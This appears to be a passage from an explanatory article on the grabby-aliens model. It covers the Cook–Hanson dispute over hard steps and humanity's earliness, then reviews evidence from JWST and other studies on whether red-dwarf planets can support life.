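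The Sun's age is another reason to suspect that *n* is low. The Sun formed 9.2 billion years after the Big Bang. Most civilizations that have appeared by now should be on older planets than ours, because those planets have had longer to complete the steps. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if L̄ is above about 20 billion years and *n* is above about 4, fewer than 10 percent of those civilizations have stars born as late as the Sun. A future deadline would not change this result, because the comparison includes only civilizations that have already appeared. Hanson and colleagues suggest that either *n* is fairly low or life completed some of its hard steps around an older star before it reached Earth.

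### Planets like ours, or all planets?

Tristan Cook, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk replication in 2022, raised a different problem with the estimate of *n*. He argues that it is a mistake to compare us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years when inferring *n* from the time Earth has left, but with civilizations on planets of every kind when calling humanity early.

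If we compare ourselves only with civilizations on planets like Earth, *n* can be large, but our date is no longer unusually early. Star formation is ending, so all civilizations on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. In the 2021 paper's standard case, about a fifth of suitable stars formed before the Sun, which would put our date at roughly the 20th percentile.

If we compare ourselves with civilizations on all planets, our planet's short life is evidence about *n*. Almost every civilization would be on a long-lived planet if *n* and L̄ were both large, but ours is not. So either *n* or L̄ is probably small, and the earliness puzzle arises only if both are large.

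Cook then estimated how likely grabby civilizations are, using a model that includes the deadline they would set. With the self-sampling assumption (SSA) applied to observers in non-grabby civilizations, the model gave a probability of about 85 percent that there are no grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region of space and time we could still affect. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe was 64 percent under more optimistic starting assumptions about how common civilizations are, and 92 percent under less optimistic ones.

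This result depends heavily on whether long-lived planets can support advanced life. If we are certain that planets around stars longer-lived than the Sun can do so, SSA makes grabby civilizations likely instead. Cook put the chance that we are alone at about 30 percent if we are certain that some planets stay habitable for at least 20 billion years, and at about 10 percent if we are certain that some stay habitable for 50 billion. Many orange dwarfs live for more than 20 billion years, so long-lived habitable planets could exist even if red dwarfs were proven barren.

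Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Cook was nearly certain that grabby civilizations exist, whether or not red-dwarf planets are habitable. SIA favours universes with many civilizations like ours, and in such universes some of the others will probably expand.

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Cook had mostly restated the puzzle. The 2021 paper had already said that without a deadline, one must assume a low *n* or a low L̄, and had offered the deadline as an alternative.

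Hanson also objected to Cook's priors. They had medians of 0, 1 and 3 for *n* and about 10 billion years for L̄, so low values were likely from the start. Cook had also tried a prior with a median of 500 billion years for L̄, and updating on the data lowered the median to 7 billion. But Hanson said that 60 percent of the resulting probability was on universes with too few grabby civilizations to set a deadline. Cook, however, reports that flat priors lead to roughly the same conclusions.

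Hanson distinguished two reasons why living on a short-lived planet is evidence for a low L̄. The weaker one is that raising L̄ adds long-lived planets to the total, so each hundredfold increase makes planets like ours a tenth as common. The stronger one is the power law, by which a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if there are two. (Hanson's post gives eight million, but 4,000 squared is 16 million.) Hanson argued that a deadline cancels this second effect.

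Cook conceded that there are other biological reasons to expect more than three hard steps, and that the prior on *n* had been naive, but stood by the criticism of the two comparisons. Cook also replied that a deadline cancels only part of the power-law effect. If planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill the universe by 20 billion years, a long-lived planet has up to 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, that makes it about 700 times as likely to succeed.

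In one of Cook's examples, with seven hard steps, lowering L̄ from 1,000 billion years to 10 billion made our situation about 10,000 times as probable, even though only the higher value produced a deadline. With several hard steps, habitable red dwarfs would therefore keep a large advantage in time as well as in numbers before any deadline. Hanson later called our yellow sun "modestly surprising", but it would then be much more surprising than that.

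## What is known about life on red-dwarf planets

Astronomers have proposed several obstacles to life on red-dwarf planets, and telescopes can now test some of them. Because of the hard-steps rule, the objection works only if such obstacles rule out nearly all of these planets, rather than just making habitable ones rarer.

An obstacle that only delays life does not help the objection, because it moves red-dwarf civilizations further into the future and leaves humanity looking just as early. Suppose life cannot begin on a planet until its star is a billion years old, and the star lasts 6.7 trillion years. The delay uses up 0.015 percent of the time available for life to evolve. If civilization requires six hard steps, this reduces the planet's chance of producing one by about 0.1 percent.

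### Bright youth and flares

A new star shines brightly while it shrinks, before it settles into steady hydrogen burning. The Sun took about 50 million years to settle. The smallest red dwarfs take up to about a billion years and are many times brighter at the start of that period than at the end. A planet orbiting one of them at the right distance for liquid water today would have been far too hot for much of that time. Its oceans could have evaporated, and ultraviolet light could then have split the water vapour, letting the hydrogen escape to space.

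Young red dwarfs also flare often and emit a lot of X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light. This radiation heats the top of a planet's atmosphere until gas escapes into space. Red dwarfs are dim, so a planet must orbit close to have the right temperature for liquid water, and there it receives a heavy dose of the radiation.

A red dwarf flares less as it ages and its spin slows. LHS 1140, a red dwarf about 49 light years away, is probably more than 3 billion years old and turns only once every 131 days. *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues, 2026) calculated that LHS 1140 b, a planet in the star's habitable zone, now receives 3 to 16 times as much X-ray light as Earth does. It probably received orders of magnitude more in the past.

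Flares that fade would only delay life, but a planet may lose its atmosphere permanently. Volcanoes could release a new one after the star calms down if the planet's interior still holds enough gas. Otherwise, the planet stays barren however long its star lasts. Heavier planets and those on wider orbits should keep their atmospheres more easily. Astronomers use the term "cosmic shoreline" for the proposed boundary between planets that keep their atmospheres and planets that lose them.

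### What the Webb telescope has found

The James Webb Space Telescope can look for an atmosphere when a planet passes in front of its star, because gases absorb starlight at particular wavelengths. It can also measure how much the total light drops when the planet passes behind the star, which shows how hot the planet's day side is. An atmosphere carries heat to the night side, so a very hot day side suggests bare rock.

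*First JWST thermal phase curves of temperate terrestrial exoplanets* (Gillon, Ducrot and colleagues, 2025) reported 59 hours of observations of TRAPPIST-1, a star of 0.09 solar masses with seven known planets. Planet b, the innermost, has a day side at about 217°C and a night side with no detectable heat, so it probably has no substantial atmosphere. Planet c's day side is about 96°C, which could mean a thin oxygen atmosphere or just paler rock. *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026) notes that measurements of planet c's heat also count against a thick, mostly carbon dioxide atmosphere.

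Rocky Worlds, a 500-hour observing programme, is extending the search to cooler planets. Connors, Monaghan and colleagues (2026), in *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set*, found that bare rock fits their four measurements of GJ 3929 b. A thin atmosphere also fits, and somewhat better than it did with only the first two measurements.

The results are much clearer for hot planets than for planets in the habitable zone:

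| Planet | Starlight received (Earth = 1) | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| GJ 3929 b | 17 | Bare rock or a thin atmosphere |
| LHS 1140 c | about 5 | Probably bare rock |
| TRAPPIST-1 b | 4.2 | Probably bare rock |
| TRAPPIST-1 c | 2.2 | Bare rock or a thin atmosphere |
| TRAPPIST-1 e | 0.65 | Undecided |
| LHS 1140 b | 0.42 | Undecided |

*A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) counts nine rocky planets cooler than about 430°C with published day-side measurements, seven of which look like bare rock. Both sides of the red-dwarf dispute could have expected these results, because planets as hot as these were the least likely to have kept their atmospheres. GJ 3929 b had the lowest priority score of the programme's nine original targets for the same reason.

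TRAPPIST-1 e is a better test, but dark and bright patches on the star leave much stronger marks on the spectra than any planet's atmosphere would, according to *Veiled in Starlight* (2026). In 2025 Glidden and colleagues found no strong evidence for or against an atmosphere on planet e, as *Modeling Volcanic Plume Heights Across Exoplanet Atmospheres* (2026) recounts. Bare rock and a nitrogen-rich atmosphere both fit the data. Three more observations gave a similar signal, according to *Coupled Photochemical-Climate Modeling of Plausible Tenuous Outgassed Atmospheres on the TRAPPIST-1 Planets* (2026). Astronomers disagree about whether airless inner planets mean that the outer ones are airless too, as *Atmospheric Reconnaissance of TRAPPIST-1 f with JWST NIRISS SOSS* (2026) notes.

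A reported detection of helium escaping from LHS 1140 b, which seemed to show that a habitable-zone planet of a red dwarf can keep an atmosphere, is now in doubt. In July 2026 Cherubim and colleagues reported that a telescope in Chile had detected the helium in September 2024. They saw none in 2025 and suggested that the escape varies. In August Bennett, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits*, reported that Webb had found no helium in four observations between 2023 and 2026, although each could have detected the reported amount. They concluded that the detection may be spurious, but that helium could still be escaping if it is detectable no more than about half the time. *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (2026) and *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026) agree, but they appear to analyse the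 same four observations, so they add little independent evidence.

Confirming a thick atmosphere on one old habitable-zone planet would be more informative than finding many airless ones. Even if astronomers examined 100 such planets with Webb and found them all airless, up to 3 percent of the rest could still have air, at the 95 percent confidence level. Under the hard-steps rule, a far smaller share than that could produce most civilizations. To exclude red dwarfs, astronomers would need a well-tested theory of why planets around them lose their air and do not regain it.

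### Permanent day and permanent night

A star's gravity stretches a nearby planet slightly, raising a bulge. If the planet spins faster than it orbits, its rotation carries the bulge ahead of the line to the star, and the star's pull on the bulge slows the spin. The slowing usually ends when the planet is tidally locked, meaning that it turns once per orbit and one side always faces the star. The Moon is locked to Earth in the same way.

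The stretching force grows with the star's mass and falls with the cube of the distance. TRAPPIST-1 e orbits at about 3 percent of the Earth-Sun distance, so its star stretches it about 3,600 times as strongly as the Sun stretches Earth. The braking grows with the square of the stretching force, so it is roughly 13 million times as strong for planets of the same size and composition.

The main danger is that the night side becomes so cold that the atmosphere freezes onto it. Gillon and colleagues ran three-dimensional climate models of TRAPPIST-1 b to see which atmospheres would survive. A nitrogen atmosphere about as thick as Earth's carried so much heat to the night side that the Webb telescope would have detected it. When the atmosphere was a hundredth as thick and contained a little carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide froze out of the air. Planet b receives four times as much starlight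 as Earth, so a planet in the habitable zone would probably need a thicker atmosphere than b to avoid this.

A tidally locked planet could also be mostly frozen and still have some open water. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *LHS 1140 b 'eyeball' exoplanet could host liquid water* (2026) describes two possibilities for that planet, either ice all over or ice with a liquid ocean where the star is always overhead.

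Tidal locking therefore makes habitable planets rarer by ruling out some planets with thinner atmospheres, but it does not exclude life on those with enough air. Unlike flares, it does not fade with time, so a planet whose air has frozen out may stay that way for as long as its star shines.

### Light and oxygen

Red dwarfs emit mostly infrared light, but the plants, algae and bacteria that produce Earth's oxygen rely mainly on visible light. Soliz and Welsh (2026), in *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life*, considered an early Earth in the place of TRAPPIST-1 e. It would receive 65 percent as much total starlight as Earth does, but only 0.9 percent as much in the range that photosynthesis normally uses.

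On Earth, oxygen took an estimated 700 million years to build up in the air after bacteria began producing it. The Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared, came about 1.7 billion years later. If oxygen production were proportional to usable light, the build-up would take 63 billion years on the red-dwarf planet, and the Cambrian explosion would come after 235 billion years.

Those figures are probably too high. Some bacteria can use slightly redder light, which raises the supply of usable light by a factor of 2.5. Bacteria adapted to dim places also reach their full rate of oxygen production in much weaker light. Soliz and Welsh's best estimates, which allow for both, are 3 billion years for oxygen to build up and 10.5 billion for a Cambrian explosion. They warn that this method probably underestimates the times. Tidal locking makes little difference, because the day side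 gets twice as much light on average but covers only half the planet.

Even the longest of these times is only a delay for a planet whose star lasts trillions of years. A wait of 235 billion years would be 3.5 percent of a 6.7-trillion-year lifetime. Soliz and Welsh's argument for excluding complex life is a separate one, about competition between bacteria.

Some bacteria photosynthesize without producing oxygen and can use infrared light. Around TRAPPIST-1, they would have 22 times as many usable photons as the oxygen producers, even after counting the slightly redder light. They probably also evolved earlier. Soliz and Welsh expect them to dominate the planet so completely that oxygen would never build up and complex animals would never appear.

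This would exclude observers who need oxygen, but the argument is speculative. The infrared-using bacteria need substances such as hydrogen sulfide, dissolved iron or hydrogen, while oxygen producers use water. Where those substances ran short, the oxygen producers could have the advantage. For the argument to hold, the infrared-using bacteria would also have to outcompete them on nearly every planet, for trillions of years. The argument applies only to the smallest and reddest stars. Soliz and Welsh cite a 2018 study that concluded that Proxima Centauri b, whose star is somewhat hotter than TRAPPIST-1, may get enough light for a substantial biosphere.

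Covone and Balbi (2026), in *Photosynthetic exergy I. Thermodynamic limits for habitable-zone planets*, calculated the most oxygen that starlight could produce with perfect absorption and no losses. For planets receiving the same total energy, the limit around a red dwarf with a surface temperature of 3,000 K was about a sixth of the limit around the Sun. Life on Earth produces only about 1/3,000 of its own limit, so the red dwarf's limit is still about 500 times Earth's output. If life around the red dwarf fell equally far short of its limit, it would produce about a sixth as much oxygen as life on Earth. That could slow the build-up of oxygen but would not by itself prevent it. The limit would be lower still for the planets of TRAPPIST-1, which is cooler than 3,000 K.

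A third study, *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (Jaziri, Carrasco and Charnay, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. It simulated the chemistry of the air on TRAPPIST-1 e. Ultraviolet light sets off reactions with methane that use up oxygen. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, blocks that light. Once enough ozone has formed, the air loses less oxygen, so more ozone forms and oxygen rises quickly. TRAPPIST-1's mix of ultraviolet light makes ozone form at lower oxygen levels, so this rapid rise began about 700 million years earlier in the simulation than on Earth.

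However, Jaziri and colleagues assumed that life on the planet would produce oxygen as it did on Earth, an assumption that Soliz and Welsh dispute. In the simulation, the runaway began when the sources of oxygen at the surface reached 83 percent of the sinks, compared with about 100 percent on Earth. This lower threshold makes little difference if the light supply has fallen by 99 percent. The simulation also left out flares, and it produced ozone near the ground at levels that might harm life.

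An early rise in oxygen would also not be enough for people. Earth's first rise brought oxygen to at most a tenth of today's level, and figures from Mills and colleagues imply that people need more than half of today's level.

### Planets covered by water

Hanson and colleagues answered obstacles like these mainly by pointing to ocean worlds, which they took to be common. Astronomers still have no reliable count of them. Bennett and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that most planets with radii more than 1.6 times Earth's are not rocky, and many of these could hold a great deal of water. But a rocky planet with a deep hydrogen atmosphere can have the same size and mass as a planet rich in water.

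LHS 1140 b shows how hard it is to tell what a red-dwarf planet is made of. It is 1.7 times as wide as Earth and 5.6 times as massive. In one model, water makes up 9 to 19 percent of its mass, or roughly 2,000 to 4,500 times the water in Earth's oceans. It could instead be a small version of Neptune. Earlier spectra from the Webb telescope favour the watery version, but Bennett and colleagues still call the planet's nature a mystery.

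So much water would remove some of the obstacles. Such a planet could lose many times the water in Earth's oceans while its star was young and bright, and hardly change. A few metres of water would protect life from most ultraviolet light, and currents could carry heat to the night side. Cherubim and colleagues also calculate that water vapour on LHS 1140 b would mostly freeze out before it reached the upper atmosphere, where it could escape to space.

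Water would make the shortage of light worse, because it absorbs red and infrared light strongly. Life around the reddest stars could photosynthesize only near the surface, where it would have less protection from flares.

Nutrients are another problem. On Earth, rain and rivers wash phosphorus and other minerals from the land into the sea, but an ocean world has no land. If its ocean is hundreds of kilometres deep, the pressure at the bottom turns water into ice even at warm temperatures, and this ice may largely cut the ocean off from the rock below.

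Ocean worlds therefore make it harder to argue that red-dwarf planets have no life, but the lack of fire on ocean worlds could still prevent observers like us from evolving there.

### How long planets stay active

Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air after weathering has locked it up in rock. If they stopped, the air of a planet like Earth would gradually run low on carbon dioxide, and the planet could freeze or its plants could starve. Volcanoes need the planet's interior to be hot, and Earth's is heated by radioactive decay and by heat left over from the planet's formation.

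Kipping cites estimates that a planet's geological activity ends roughly 5 to 10 billion years after it forms. These figures are uncertain because they depend on models of how planets cool, and Earth is the only planet known to have both plate tectonics and life. A heavier planet, or one with more uranium and thorium, would stay active for longer.

Tides could provide extra heat on red-dwarf planets. If a planet's orbit is slightly oval, the star's pull on it varies, which flexes the planet and warms its interior, as happens on Jupiter's volcanic moon Io. Connors and colleagues found signs that GJ 3929 b has such an orbit. But tides also tend to make orbits circular, which ends the heating unless other planets keep disturbing the orbit.

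A planet's radioactive heat cannot last as long as a small red dwarf. Thorium-232, the longest-lived of the main heat sources, loses half its atoms every 14 billion years. After 100 billion years, less than 1 percent of the thorium would remain, and almost none of the uranium. If life needs this heat, planets cannot stay habitable for trillions of years.

That limit alone is too high to support the objection. With several hard steps, the objection requires a limit close to the uncertain estimates of 5 to 10 billion years.

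If planets do age that quickly, delays matter much more. By Soliz and Welsh's best estimate, the Cambrian explosion would come 10.5 billion years after photosynthesis begins, too late on a planet that stays active for only 10 billion. If the star's bright early phase lasted one billion years, it would take up a tenth of that planet's habitable period and, with six hard steps, cut the planet's chance of producing a civilization by nearly half.
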